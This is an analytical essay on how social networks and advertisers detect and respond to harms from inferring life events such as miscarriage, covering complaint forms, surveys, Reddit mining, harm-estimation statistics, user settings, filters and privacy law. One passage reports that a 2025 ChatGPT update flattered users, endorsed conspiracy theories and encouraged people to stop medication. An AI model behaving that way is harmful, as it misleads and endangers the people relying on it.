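Anna knows that the pram advertisements hurt her, which is hard to discover through testing or incident databases. Whether the network's staff find out depends on how she reports it. Tapping "hide ad" takes a second but gives them almost no information. A public post or a formal report can explain what happened, but it takes time and means telling strangers about her miscarriage.

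### Hide buttons and complaint forms

When a user taps "hide ad", the network might record the user, the advertisement, the time and a reason chosen from a short menu. Suppose that 1,000 people hide a pram advertisement and choose "not relevant to me". Of these, 600 never wanted a pram, 395 have already bought one and five have lost a pregnancy. The network stores the same reason for all of them. Showing car seats instead would be sensible for the 395, but it would remind the other five of their loss. Gillian Brockell believed that something like this happened to her after she marked baby advertisements as irrelevant.

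A complaint form gives people more room, but its categories usually follow the platform's policies. Arturo Bejar, who ran the group responsible for user safety at Facebook until 2015, told a US Senate subcommittee that platforms often make people misdescribe an experience to fit one of these categories (*Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar*, 2023). He says his team knew by 2015 that well over 90% of the issues people reported broke no company policy. In half of the cases that teenagers flagged as their most intense bad experiences, the content looked harmless to outside observers. A reviewer who received Anna's complaint would probably find nothing wrong with the pram and close the case.

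Bejar's team tried a different form for teenagers. It asked what was happening, what they felt and how strongly, in wording the team had tested with them. An early version covered bullying and harassment, and 11% of 13- and 14-year-olds completed it. A later version had more steps but covered more kinds of problem, and 82% completed it. Bejar is describing his own work and gives few details, and the two versions covered different problems. Still, the longer form had a much higher completion rate, so length was probably not what had put people off.

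When Bejar returned as a consultant in 2019, the form and the support tools for bullied teenagers were gone, and nobody on Instagram's well-being team knew about the earlier work. He wants platforms to let people say why a recommended video bothers them, with choices such as "it makes me feel bad about myself". He says Facebook and Instagram already had this kind of feedback tool for advertisements.

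### Asking people who did not complain

A survey can reach people who would never have filed a complaint. Wu, Bice and colleagues (2023), in *The Slow Violence of Surveillance Capitalism*, asked 1,275 American adults on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, whether they had recently felt violated by targeted advertising. A third of them, 420 people, said yes. The researchers invited them to describe what had happened, and 315 did. The other 105 declined, although the payment was the same either way.

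One researcher read all the accounts and labelled what they described, and a second applied the labels independently. The team then grouped them into four kinds of harm.

| Harm | What it covers | One participant's account |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological distress | Painful feelings or loss of peace of mind | Mentioned wanting a new phone on a private call, saw advertisements for one and wondered what else Google had heard |
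| Loss of autonomy | Lack of consent or control, including over what other people learn | Talked to a friend about the friend's divorce, then saw advertisements for divorce lawyers and feared a spouse would misunderstand |
| Constriction of behaviour | Giving up something useful to avoid the advertisements | Booked therapy online, saw advertisements about depression and now books only by phone |
| Algorithmic marginalisation and traumatisation | Advertisements that single out a personal trait or vulnerability | Looked up headstones for a grandmother and still sees related advertisements several times a day |

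A test before release could easily miss constriction of behaviour, because the harm lies in what the person stops doing. A tester could examine every advertisement about depression without learning that somebody had stopped booking online. Wu and colleagues add that phoning can be very hard for people with social anxiety, some of whom may be looking for a therapist.

The divorce was also someone else's. Another participant had researched a heart-valve operation for a friend and then saw reminders of the friend's illness on most websites. An engineer might count both cases as wrong inferences about the user and try to make the software more accurate. That would remove the heart advertisements only if the software could tell a worried friend from a patient.

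A third of respondents said yes, but this is a poor estimate of the share of people harmed by life-event inference, because many of the accounts concern everyday purchases such as guitars, flooring and electric bicycles. Wu and colleagues also note earlier findings that Americans who do paid online tasks may worry about privacy more than the general public. On the other hand, people often played down their own experiences. One began by saying that it might not seem like "a hugely violating deal".

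The accounts are better evidence of what upset people than of what the software did. Several participants suspected that their phones were listening to them, a theory that journalists and researchers have repeatedly debunked. And 140 of the 315 named no company or website, which matters because a company cannot act on a complaint if nobody knows where to send it.

### Instagram's own survey

Instagram did something similar on a larger scale in the summer of 2021, with an internal survey known as BEEF, after the company's "Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework". Slides describing the survey became public as a court exhibit (Instagram, 2024). It covered 22 issues, including bullying, unwanted sexual advances, app crashes and seeing too many advertisements. Each respondent answered questions about five issues, chosen at random, and 51.6% had experienced at least one of their five in the previous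 week. The share who had experienced any of the 22 must have been higher.

Bejar compared the survey with formal reports in an email to Meta's leaders in October 2021. He wrote that 51% of people had a bad experience each week, that 1% of those people reported the content, and that 2% of those who reported it got it taken down. For a million users, this works out as follows:

bad experience: 1,000,000 × 51% = 510,000

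reported it: 510,000 × 1% = 5,100

got it removed: 5,100 × 2% = 102

The comparison is a little unfair to the reporting system, because some of the 22 issues, such as crashes, involve no content to report. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic" in a deposition quoted in Claims Journal's *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude* (2026). His criticism has some merit, since Instagram's researchers first put the share of 13- to 15-year-olds who had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week at 24.4%, and later cut it to 13%. But the gap between the survey and the reports is too wide for errors of that size to explain. If only a fifth of the 510,000 had actually had a bad experience, and all 5,100 reports came from them, 95% of them would still have reported nothing.

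None of the 22 questions mentions grief, pregnancy or any other life event. Anna could truthfully have said that she saw too many advertisements, lacked control over what she saw or was concerned about her data, but none of these answers would have revealed the miscarriage to Instagram. Her best chance of showing that something was wrong would have been the follow-up questions, which asked about one of the issues a respondent had experienced, including which emotions she felt and for how long. An analyst who noticed that a few people complaining of "too many ads" had felt sad for days might have wondered why.

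The survey was probably large enough to include women like her. The Record gives the number of respondents as "238,00", presumably a slip for 238,000. If baby advertisements that week had upset one user in 5,000 after a loss, a sample of 238,000 would include about 48 such users. An open question, such as "Has anything you saw here upset you this week?", would have let them report it.

Instagram used a fixed list so that it could measure the same problems every six months and compare groups of users. It drew the 22 issues from a larger framework built on interviews, complaints, app reviews and social media posts, and it planned to look for new issues before the next survey. But a harm could get onto the list only if people had already raised it elsewhere and a researcher had recognised it as a separate problem.

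### Searching public posts

People also complain in public without being asked. In April 2025 OpenAI changed the model behind ChatGPT, and users posted examples of it flattering them, endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI reversed the change about a week later. Dai and colleagues think the company was lucky that examples of this fault spread so easily online. The fault affected almost everyone, and people could demonstrate it with a funny screenshot. Showing cot advertisements to bereaved mothers affects few people, and hardly any of them would share the advertisements for fun.

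Companies can find harms by reading posts systematically instead of waiting for one to go viral. For *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) collected 5.7 million posts from 1,000 Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model picked out about 575,000 that seemed to describe harm or distress from AI, summarised each one and extracted short descriptions of the problems. It then merged similar descriptions and sorted the most common into 12 categories with 47 subcategories. The analysis cost about $3,500 in computing.

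One subcategory is grief at the loss of an AI companion, with 8,477 Reddit posts. The number of posts jumped in August 2025, when OpenAI first withdrew the model GPT-4o, and again in February 2026, when it retired the model for good. Some users described the loss as a bereavement. Rowe and colleagues could see the jump in their data within days, but they found no direct equivalent of this harm in the expert lists of AI harms that they reviewed. They also cite researchers' earlier warnings that people could become distressed when a companion service changes, so the harm had been foreseen before Reddit users described it.

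The method would probably be much worse at finding reports of Anna's problem. Rowe and colleagues chose the 1,000 communities with the highest proportion of posts about AI harm and included about one in ten posts from those communities in the final collection. A support group for pregnancy loss, where perhaps one post in 500 mentions an advertisement, would be unlikely to be chosen.

Even if such a post came from a community that did qualify, it could still be filtered out, because the researchers told the model to exclude posts that did not explicitly refer to an AI tool. "The algorithm keeps showing me prams" might pass, since their definition of AI includes automated decision-making, but "Why is Instagram still showing me prams?" probably would not. The researchers also dropped posts of fewer than 50 words and did not collect comments, where many people reply that the same thing happened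 to them.

The post could also be lost when the model built the categories. After merging, about 43,000 descriptions of problems remained, and the researchers kept the 20,000 mentioned in the most posts. A rare complaint about advertisements after a miscarriage could miss this cutoff, or it could survive by merging into a broader description, such as "insensitive advertising", that omits the miscarriage. The subcategory for recommender systems is defined by filter bubbles, extreme content and the suppression of viewpoints, so the post would fit poorly there.

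These choices suit the researchers' aim of finding widespread concerns about AI. Someone looking for life-event harms could instead choose communities by life event and search support groups for any mention of an app, a feed or an advertisement. The searcher would have to think of the life event, such as bereavement, but not of the particular content involved, such as prams or photographs. The search might also trouble people in those groups, who wrote for one another and not for an advertising company. Rowe and colleagues published only summaries and paraphrased quotes, so that nobody could search for the original posts.

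Reddit's users are also younger, more often male and more often American than the general public, so its posts are a particularly weak guide to how often women have this experience. A search like this is more useful for finding out that a harm exists.

### How single reports become a pattern

An organised scheme can collect reports without relying on a survey or on what people happen to post. In the version that Dai and colleagues call aggregated individual reporting, people affected by a particular system can report bad experiences at any time. An organiser combines the reports, and certain patterns in them lead to action. The organiser could be the company that runs the system, a customer that uses it, or an outsider such as a regulator or charity.

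Dai and colleagues' main model is the American system for reporting side effects of vaccines. A single report of heart inflammation after a vaccination proves little, because some people would have developed it anyway, so officials look for side effects that people report more often than expected. Doctors had noticed cases of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, and later analysis of the reports helped show that the extra risk was mainly in younger men.

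A network could apply the same reasoning to advertisements. Suppose that it normally receives three reports a month from people upset by an advertisement after a loss, and one month it receives 12. If nothing had changed and the reports were independent, the chance of receiving at least 12 would be:

P(12 or more, when the average is 3) ≈ 0.00007

Chance would produce a rise this large in about one month in 14,000, so it is a poor explanation. A change to the software could have caused the rise, but so could a newspaper article that prompted more people to report. Staff therefore have reason to investigate, which would require reading the reports.

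This test would not have caught the pram advertisements, which had been upsetting people for years, because the average already includes any harm that was there from the start. A better test would compare products. If prams drew 40 reports of distress per million views and sofas drew two, somebody should find out why, even if both rates had been steady for a decade.

Collecting reports achieves less if nobody combines them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint it receives to the company concerned, which must respond. Academics who later analysed the complaints together found troubling trends, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or new law that resulted from such analysis. In 2020 and 2021, by contrast, Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, gave volunteers a browser extension for reporting YouTube videos they regretted watching. The combined reports showed that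 YouTube had recommended a disproportionate share of these videos, and that people who did not speak English were worst affected. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether it had changed anything as a result.

Wu and colleagues want consumer groups to build similar tools for distressing advertisements. They point out that American courts often doubt that a privacy violation has caused real harm, while the Federal Trade Commission has accepted since 1980 that small harms can add up to a substantial one. They also suggest counting what people do to avoid advertisements. The participant who now phones to book therapy may never complain about an advertisement, but could report how much extra time the change has taken.

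### Users as auditors

Users can also look for harms together. Deng and colleagues' *WeAudit* (2025) is a system in which ordinary users examine generative AI, compare findings with others and report problems to the people who build it. The researchers tested it with users and industry professionals. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor, from several of the same researchers, that adds AI agents. The agents suggest things to try, point out possible failures, draft the report and combine findings from many sessions for a company's staff.

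Users may notice problems that a professional auditor would miss. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (Zhao, Cha and colleagues, 2026), which draws on workshops with 22 public-school educators in Hawai'i, gives the example of asking ChatGPT about Captain Cook's relationship with the islands. ChatGPT replied that Hawaiians had welcomed him at first and that his visit ended tragically with his death. It left out the diseases his crew brought, which killed thousands of Hawaiians, and his attempt to kidnap a ruling chief. An auditor who did not know this history could easily have accepted the answer. A man whose wife has just died has the same kind of advantage over an auditor when he looks at his own feed.

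Feeds are harder for users to audit together than chatbots. Anyone can ask ChatGPT the same question about Captain Cook and compare the answers, but nobody else can load Anna's feed. She could share screenshots of the prams, but these would also show whatever else the network had inferred about her. Other users would have to take her word for how the pram made her feel, which is reasonable, but a company would also need her history to reproduce the fault.

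Suggestions from an AI agent could help someone who does not know where to begin. They could also steer people towards familiar problems, as instructions for red-teaming exercises do, so it would make sense to ask people what bothered them before showing them a list of possible failures.

### Estimating what nobody has reported yet

Suppose a charity collects 200 reports of distressing recommendations and sorts them into 40 kinds, 12 of which appear only once and six exactly twice. The charity can use these counts to estimate how many kinds it has not yet seen, with the methods ecologists use to estimate how many species in a forest they have not yet found.

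The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next report will be of a new kind. It divides the number of kinds seen once by the total number of reports:

P(next report is of a new kind) ≈ 12 / 200 = 6%

This works because any report can be treated as if it had arrived last. For 12 of the 200 reports, none of the other 199 is of the same kind, so each of those 12 would have been a surprise if it had arrived last. We therefore estimate that about 6% of reports are surprises at this stage, though with only 200 reports the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 11%.

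Chao's estimator, from the statistician Anne Chao, gives the total number of kinds, including those that nobody has reported. It also uses the number of kinds seen exactly twice:

total kinds ≈ 40 + 12² / (2 × 6) = 40 + 12 = 52

If many kinds have been reported once and few twice, the charity is probably still discovering the common ones and has many left to find. If most kinds have been reported repeatedly, it has probably found nearly every kind that people report. The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the counts. If three of the six kinds reported twice had each been reported a third time, it would rise from 52 to 64. Statisticians usually treat the estimate as a lower limit, because very rare kinds have almost no effect on the counts.

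Finding the missing kinds would take patience. If 12 remain and together they account for 6% of future reports, each accounts for 0.5% on average. After another 200 reports, there would still be a 37% chance of having missed any particular one of them:

(1 − 0.005)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Both estimates assume that reports arrive independently and that the mixture of harms stays the same. A famous open letter could break these assumptions by prompting a hundred similar reports, and a redesigned app could break them too. The estimates also assume that the charity sorts reports consistently. They fall if a volunteer files Anna's report under "irrelevant advertising", because a new kind of harm is then counted as an old one. They rise if another volunteer gives every product its own category.

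The more serious problem is that some kinds of harm may never be reported. Suppose there are another 20 such kinds. The charity would have the same 200 reports, with the same 12 kinds seen once and the same six seen twice, so it would still estimate 52 kinds when the true number was 72. The 6% is the chance that the next report will be of a new kind, so it doesn't account for people who are hurt and don't report it.

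Many people harmed by life-event inference probably don't report it. One of Wu and colleagues' participants, who is transgender and not out at work, saw a large phone advertisement for a trans pride flag while sitting with coworkers before a meeting. The participant put the phone away and no longer opens it around them. Reporting the advertisement would mean coming out to a stranger. Someone relapsing into an eating disorder may welcome diet advertisements and not want to complain. Others leave the platform without reporting anything, like the people who stayed off Facebook around the anniversary of a death.

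More reports from the same people would not solve this. Dai and colleagues suggest gathering separate evidence about who reports and who does not. For example, the charity could ask a random sample of users an open question and compare their answers with the reports it already has. If the survey found several kinds of harm that had never been reported, the charity's estimate of 52 would be too low. The survey would still miss people who would not disclose the harm there either.

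### The cost to the people who report

All of these methods have the drawback that somebody must be hurt first. The number of people hurt before a pattern appears depends on how many of them report it:

people hurt = reports needed / share who report

If the network needs 12 reports to notice a problem and 1% of the people affected report it, the advertisements will have hurt 1,200 people before the network notices. If better forms raised that share to 10%, the number would fall to 120. The reporting system determines how long the harm goes on before someone notices, even though it does not cause the harm.

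Reporting also takes effort, and the people who have to do it may be in no state to. The burden is unequal, as Cha warned about correcting personalised systems. A woman whose pregnancy goes well sees useful advertisements and has nothing to report, while Anna has to find the form, choose a reason and explain herself, possibly several times on several platforms. The educators in Hawai'i similarly wanted to check AI-generated teaching materials, but Zhao and colleagues note that educators often lack the time, tools or training.

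A useful report may also require Anna to give the network the fact it had failed to infer. An independent charity could collect the reports and pass on only the pattern. But the charity couldn't see when the company changed its software, and it would need money. Dai and colleagues note that many such projects depend on grants and that some have disappeared. A company can more easily pay for its own system, but it can also ignore what it learns. Bejar says Mark Zuckerberg never replied to his email about the Instagram survey.

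Other people could take on some of the reporting. For example, a charity could pay people who had a miscarriage some years ago and are willing to talk about it, so that someone who had one last week would not have to do so. Wu and colleagues paid participants $1.50 for a survey that took about five minutes. That is a modest amount, but platforms usually pay less for a complaint.

The objection to waiting for reports is strongest when somebody could have foreseen the harm. A network that waited for 12 reports before considering the harm from pram advertisements would let them hurt 1,200 women first, even though a midwife could have warned it. The objection is weaker for harms like the one caused by a holiday photograph of a man's wife with the friend she later left him for, because perhaps only the man could have told Facebook what the photograph meant.

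## Rules and controls added afterwards, and whether they work

When a company responds to a reported harm, it has to turn one person's account into an instruction that software can apply to millions of people, and the instruction usually leaves out part of the account. When Gillian Brockell complained about baby advertisements after her stillbirth, Facebook pointed her to a setting for the topic "parenting". The topic covers products and doesn't record a death or its date, so the setting could not turn on automatically. Brockell had to find it herself within weeks of losing her son.

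### Facebook's setting for parenting advertisements

Facebook's setting for turning off parenting ads had problems from early on. According to *Woman slams social media firms for baby ads after stillbirth*, Rob Goldman, Facebook's vice-president of advertising, told Brockell that it "still needs improvement". Silicon Republic's *Bereaved mother criticises tech firms over targeted baby ads* reports that she saw an ad for adoption services even with parenting ads switched off. Two months earlier, a bereaved mother in the UK had complained that she still saw cot ads four months after her daughter died and that changing her settings had made no difference, which Facebook blamed on a bug.

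By 2021, Facebook users could ask to see fewer advertisements about politics, parenting, alcohol and pets, and the company planned to add gambling and weight loss, according to Popular Science's *Facebook is making a big change in how it serves ads*. The list has since grown unevenly. The BBC's *The women taking Meta to task after their baby loss* reports that when Hayley Dawe, who had lost twins during pregnancy, looked through the topics in 2025, she could opt out of wrestling, chocolate and board games, but not pregnancy.

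Opting out of the "Parenting" category would have suited Dawe badly. She has a six-year-old daughter and might have lost advertisements she wanted, while the ones that upset her, for maternity wear, pregnancy pillows and tracker apps, might not have counted as parenting. She marked some of the advertisements as spam but was still seeing similar ones three weeks later. Arturo Bejar told the BBC that the spam button "was not connected to anything", though he left Meta in 2021 and the company may have changed it since. Meta replied that its systems were not perfect and encouraged people to opt out of certain categories.

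### The "See less" experiment

Complaints like Dawe's cannot show how well a setting works, because nobody knows what she would have seen without it. Castleman and Korolova tested this in a randomised experiment with 201 Facebook users in early 2024. They assigned the topic "parenting" to the 110 users who lived with a child under ten, and "body weight control" to the 91 who had dieted and were interested in fitness.

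Each participant first shared eight advertisements from their feed. About a week later, the researchers asked a random half of each group to mark "See less" for their topic. Participants shared seven more advertisements at that point and another seven a week later, for a total of 3,868. The researchers scored each advertisement 1 if it was directly about the topic, 0.5 if somewhat related and 0 otherwise. The table shows the average share of related advertisements, based on these scores.

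| | Before | Straight after | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parenting, marked "See less" | 16.3% | 10.8% | 13.9% |
| Parenting, setting unchanged | 13.0% | 12.3% | 19.1% |
| Weight control, marked "See less" | 3.8% | 6.0% | 11.4% |
| Weight control, setting unchanged | 2.9% | 12.0% | 16.1% |

Weight-control advertisements became more common in both groups, probably because of the experiment. Many participants had at first seen no advertisements related to their topic, so the researchers asked them to visit the websites of companies such as Pampers or Noom, which report visits to Meta. This was reasonable to test, since someone who has had a miscarriage may well keep visiting pregnancy websites after changing the setting.

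Among the parents, the share of parenting advertisements fell by 2.4 percentage points for those who used the setting and rose by 6.1 points for those who did not. If the setting caused this 8.5-point difference, it removed more than a third of the parenting advertisements the first group would otherwise have seen. But the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.229). Chance alone would produce one at least this large in about 23% of such experiments. The result for weight control was similar (p = 0.129). Castleman and Korolova call the control ineffective, which is a stronger conclusion than these figures support.

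The main difficulty is that seven advertisements are very few. One pram more or less changes a person's share by 14 points, which is more than the whole gap between the groups. Suppose that parenting makes up 15% of someone's advertisements and the setting cuts this to 10%. The chance that she sees none at all among seven is then:

without the setting: 0.85⁷ ≈ 32%

with the setting: 0.90⁷ ≈ 48%

Even if a setting worked this well, a study this small would often fail to detect the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a cut at the paper's threshold (p < 0.1), the researchers would have needed more than 150 parents in each group, but they had only 110 altogether. Only 46 of the parents and 28 of the dieters used the setting, which is fewer than half. If the people who skipped it differed from those who used it, the comparison was no longer fully random.

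The experiment did find a significant difference between kinds of parent. Among those who marked "See less", the share for women aged 25 to 45 rose from 15.5% to 18.3%, while for everyone else it fell from 18.7% to 4.1% (p = 0.021, or 0.085 after correcting for the number of tests). These women are the most likely to be new parents and to need the setting after a loss. The result makes sense if the software treats age and sex as evidence of interest in baby products. But it is fragile, because the published averages imply that "everyone else" was only about a dozen people, and the comparison does not show what happened to women of the same age who left the setting alone.

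### Advertisements that no topic label explains

Facebook tells users on its help page that if they choose "See less" for a topic, they will get fewer advertisements on it and advertisers cannot target them by an interest in it. Blocking that targeting has little effect if a pram maker never chose an interest and left Advantage+ to find its customers. Castleman and Korolova looked for signs of this in the "Why am I seeing this ad?" explanations that Facebook attaches to advertisements. Most explanations for advertisements on the unwanted topics contained only general facts, such as that the advertiser wanted to reach adults in the United States. The same was true of 67% of advertisements for local businesses, which must have had some way of finding people nearby. This evidence is circumstantial, since an explanation can be incomplete, but it fits their suspicion that advertisers were relying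 on Advantage+ to find customers.

The first promise is more useful, and Facebook could keep it regardless of how an advertiser finds its audience. It would have to check what each advertisement shows just before delivery and withhold any that show prams. Facebook's software could already classify the hidden images in the 2019 experiments by Ali and colleagues, so it should be able to recognise a pram.

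No repeat of the experiment seems to have been published as of late 2026. Meanwhile, Meta has moved further from interest labels. MediaPost's *Meta Further Consolidates Ad-Targeting Options* reports that the company keeps merging and removing detailed targeting options. By Meta's figures, the median cost of a sale or other result fell by 22.6% when advertisers stopped using these options to exclude people. If "See less" still works mainly through interest labels, it may be less effective now than in 2024.

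Meta's rule for teenagers doesn't depend on them selecting topics they want to avoid. Meta said in *Continuing to Create Age-Appropriate Ad Experiences for Teens* (2023) that it would use only a teenager's age and location to choose her advertisements. A 17-year-old who miscarries should therefore not see prams because of her searches, even if nobody at Meta thought of miscarriage when making the rule. A 27-year-old woman still has to find the right topic herself to limit such advertisements.

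### Opt-outs that ask for no reason

Some retailers have a simpler version of the topic setting. In 2019 the British florist Bloom & Wild began letting customers opt out of its Mother's Day emails, and many other shops have copied the idea. The same opt-out works for someone whose mother has died, someone who no longer speaks to her mother and someone who has just had a miscarriage, and none of them has to tell the shop why.

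Letting customers opt out of Mother's Day emails works partly because the day has a known date and the shop controls its own mailing list. Adverts for prams, by contrast, can appear on any day and come from any number of advertisers. The invitation to opt out is also a message about Mother's Day, and a person who shops in twenty places may receive twenty of them.

Facebook's Memories feature has opt-outs too, but the users Lustig and colleagues interviewed did not know about them. Hiding a person also doesn't suit someone like Dana, who wanted to see memories of her late grandfather, but only at one time of year.

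All these controls also leave the work to the person who has been hurt. The Miscarriage Association, a charity, suggests in *Targeted advertising and how to stop it* that anyone who finds the steps too difficult ask a relative or friend to do them. This is sensible, but it requires telling that person about the miscarriage.

### Detecting a loss in order to respect it

Automatic protection would remove this burden. Still Standing Magazine's *Companies Seem to Know Everything About Us* (2018), written for bereaved parents, repeats Brockell's question about why software that detects a pregnancy cannot detect its end. The software often could, but the platform would then hold an estimate that a user had lost a baby, which is even more private than the pregnancy. In an American state that bans abortion, the police might also be interested in a record that a pregnancy had ended early, because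 the software could not reliably tell a miscarriage from an abortion.

The harm a mistake does depends on how the platform uses its estimate. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 pregnant women lose the pregnancy, and the software detects 80 of them but wrongly flags 2% of the other 900, or 18 women. If the platform quietly stops showing prams to everyone it flags, the 18 lose some advertisements and probably never notice. If it recommends bereavement counselling, as it might under Golpayegani's proposal, it could frighten 18 women who are still pregnant. A platform that infers losses should therefore use the inference only to stop showing content, and should not let advertisers or other parts of the company see it.

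The company could avoid the inference altogether by letting its estimates of pregnancy expire. Suppose that it forgets a pregnancy after four weeks in which the user does nothing related to babies. In the earlier example, 90% of weeks were silent after a loss and 60% during a continuing pregnancy. The chance of four silent weeks in a row is then:

after a loss: 0.90⁴ ≈ 66%

pregnancy continuing: 0.60⁴ ≈ 13%

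Four weeks after their losses, 66 of the 100 bereaved women would no longer count as pregnant, and neither would about 117 of the other 900. The pregnant women could get their advertisements back by clicking on a pram, and the platform would not have to guess why anyone had stopped clicking. Pausing on an image should not renew the estimate, because Anna's look at a picture of a newborn would then restart the four weeks.

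Expiry is harder when the pregnancy is encoded in a list of numbers, because it has no date attached. The platform could delete old clicks and searches and recalculate the numbers, but this would also erase her interest in gardening. Expiry also does little for bereavement, where the painful item is often a ten-year-old photograph that the user may want to keep.

Eric Meyer proposed that Year in Review ask users first, an approach that suits photographs better. For *Unraveling Entangled Feeds* (2026), Milton, Runningen and colleagues had 21 people with depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder design a feed that would support their well-being. Their designs gave users more explicit control and let them tell the platform what they had meant by an action. With such a feed, Anna could say that she had paused over the newborn because it hurt to see. The workshops collected sketches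 and ideas, so they do not show how many people would bother to explain themselves in daily use.

If a network asks only women it has inferred to have miscarried whether they still want to see baby products, the question will reveal the inference to them, and perhaps to anyone looking over their shoulder. It would be kinder to ask everyone who clicks on prams, at the start, how long they want to see them.

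### A filter that works for the user

The user could tell her own software about the loss instead of telling the platform. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Filtering Discomforting Recommendations with Large Language Models*, built a browser extension called DiscomfortFilter for Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. They first interviewed 15 people about the "Not Interested" buttons on existing platforms. Thirteen found the options too vague, and eleven worried that something they wanted to hide for a while might disappear for good. The second worry is especially relevant to life events because grief changes over time.

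DiscomfortFilter watches which recommendations the user clicks and which she ignores. A language model uses these to list her apparent interests, and she can discuss the list with the tool and say what she would rather not see. The tool proposes a rule in ordinary language, which she can edit, switch off or delete. A language model then checks each recommendation against the active rules and hides it if it matches one. The tool also logs what it hides, so that she can correct it.

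One participant found that Zhihu had inferred an interest in conflicts between mothers-in-law and daughters-in-law, and wrote a rule to hide posts about them. The rule also hid posts about a novel she liked, so she added an exception for fiction. A menu of topics is unlikely to have an entry for this, but she could write the rule herself without Zhihu's designers having foreseen the need for it.

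Twenty-four people used the tool for a week, and all of them preferred it to the "Not Interested" button. It checked an average of 1,093 recommendations per person and hid 124. To measure its accuracy, each participant judged ten hidden and ten visible items. They found that the tool had correctly hidden 173 of the 240 hidden items, a precision of 72.1%, and should also have hidden 32 of the 240 visible ones. From these figures, Liu and colleagues report that it caught 84.4% of the discomforting items (173 out of 205).

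That 84.4% is much too favourable, because half of the judged items were hidden ones, compared with only 11% of the items in people's feeds. Applying the same error rates to an average week gives a different picture:

caught: 124 × 173/240 ≈ 89

missed: 969 × 32/240 ≈ 129

share caught: 89 / (89 + 129) ≈ 41%

On this estimate, the filter missed more discomforting recommendations than it hid. It still hid about 89 of them in a week, along with 35 harmless ones. Anna might find that worthwhile, though she would still see some prams. Newer language models would probably do better.

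The rules may also have changed what Zhihu recommended. Over five days, the share of recommendations that a typical rule hid fell steadily, perhaps because users could no longer click on the hidden items and Zhihu's software counted the missing clicks as a lack of interest. There was no comparison group, so some of the fall may have had other causes.

Setting up the filter takes effort. Participants' conversations with it ran to about 35 messages each during the week, which is a lot to ask of someone newly bereaved. The extension also reads only text and works only in a browser, while many people see advertisements as pictures in a phone app. The language model ran on a server, although the rest of the data stayed on the user's device. In a separate test of predicting clicks, a small model rivalled some much larger commercial ones, so a future version might run entirely on the user's phone.

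### Washington State's law on inferred health data

Few complaints lead to a law. A woman who lost her baby at 21 weeks started a UK Parliament petition, *Require social platforms let users change algorithms after baby loss/miscarriage*. It closed with 389 signatures, short of the 10,000 needed for a government response.

Washington State's My Health My Data Act, signed in April 2023, regulates how businesses collect and share health data. Most of it has applied to larger companies since 31 March 2024 and to small ones since 30 June 2024. Its definition of health data, in Washington State Legislature's *RCW 19.373.010*, includes information that a business derives from non-health information "by any means, including algorithms or machine learning". *Protecting Washingtonians' Personal Health Data and Privacy* (2025), from the Washington State Attorney General's Office, gives the example of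 a retailer's "pregnancy prediction score", reported in 2012, which can only be the one Andrew Pole developed at Target.

The Act protects what a shop infers from purchases but not the purchases themselves. Records of buying lotion and zinc tablets are ordinary shopping data until the shop uses them to estimate that a customer is pregnant. This is narrower than the European court's view that an order for a non-prescription medicine is itself health data. It is also easier for shops to follow, since they can sell toilet paper without needing consent to record the sale.

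A score like Target's clearly falls under the Act, but it is less clear how the Act applies to a platform that stores only numbers and predicts clicks. The Washington State Attorney General's Office says that non-health data is outside the law if the business does not process it to identify someone's health status or associate her with one. A platform could argue that its software does neither. A regulator could answer that the statute also mentions "proxy" and "emergent" data, and that software which treats Anna like other pregnant women has associated her with pregnancy, regardless of what its engineers call the numbers. The regulator's reading is closer to the purpose of the law, but a court might not accept it.

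Even on that reading, the Act might not have stopped Anna's advertisements. It relies heavily on consent, which she might have given in April, when she was happily browsing prams. It also lets people have their health data deleted, including from backups, but Anna would have to ask. The Act sets no expiry date for a pregnancy estimate, and it does not cover bereavement or breakups unless the data also reveals something about the person's health.

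Washington's attorney general can enforce the Act, and individuals can sue. Terms.Law's *My fertility app reaches Washington users* notes that individuals must prove an injury and show that the violation caused it. They sue under the state's consumer-protection law, which requires an injury to business or property, so distress at seeing a recommended cot would probably not count.

### Tanya O'Carroll's settlement with Meta

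In 2017, Tanya O'Carroll, a British human rights campaigner, noticed ads about babies and motherhood on Facebook before she had told her family and friends that she was pregnant. According to Computer Weekly's *Meta settles lawsuit over surveillance business model*, she sued in November 2022 under Article 21 of the UK GDPR, which lets people object to the use of their data for direct marketing. This right does not depend on any list of sensitive subjects.

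Meta argued that its advertisements were not direct marketing because advertisers could target only groups of at least 100 people. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data-protection law in the UK, intervened on O'Carroll's side. It argued in writing that Meta was using her data for direct marketing and that she had what the ICO's summary of the case called an "absolute right" to object. The ICO's view seems better because, even if a pram maker addresses a group, Meta still uses each woman's own data to decide whether she belongs in it.

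Inforrm's *Law and Media Round Up* (2025) dates the settlement between O'Carroll and Meta to 21 March 2025, a few days before the hearing. Meta agreed to stop using her personal data to target advertisements at her. It did not accept her argument, and no court ruled on it, so the settlement binds Meta only towards her. The regulator, the ICO, said in its *Statement on O'Carroll vs Meta* (2025) that organisations must give people a clear way to opt out, and invited people to complain if a company ignored their objection.

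O'Carroll's remedy is broader than any topic setting. If Meta uses none of her data for advertising, it cannot target her over a pregnancy, a death, a divorce or a life event that nobody has thought to list. As far as she and her lawyers know, she is the only one of more than 50 million British Facebook users with this protection. The BBC reports that more than 10,000 others, or about one user in 5,000, have sent Meta objections. Open Rights Group says in *Meta fails to respect data rights with consent or pay scheme* that Meta has not honoured these objections.

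In September 2025 Meta announced that British users could either accept personalised advertising or pay from £2.99 a month for a version without advertisements. The UK's data protection regulator said that Meta had taken steps to address its non-compliance, partly by lowering the price (ICO, 2025). The bereaved women who spoke to the BBC were less impressed, and one of them, Dawe, asked why she should have to pay when the free settings did not seem to work.

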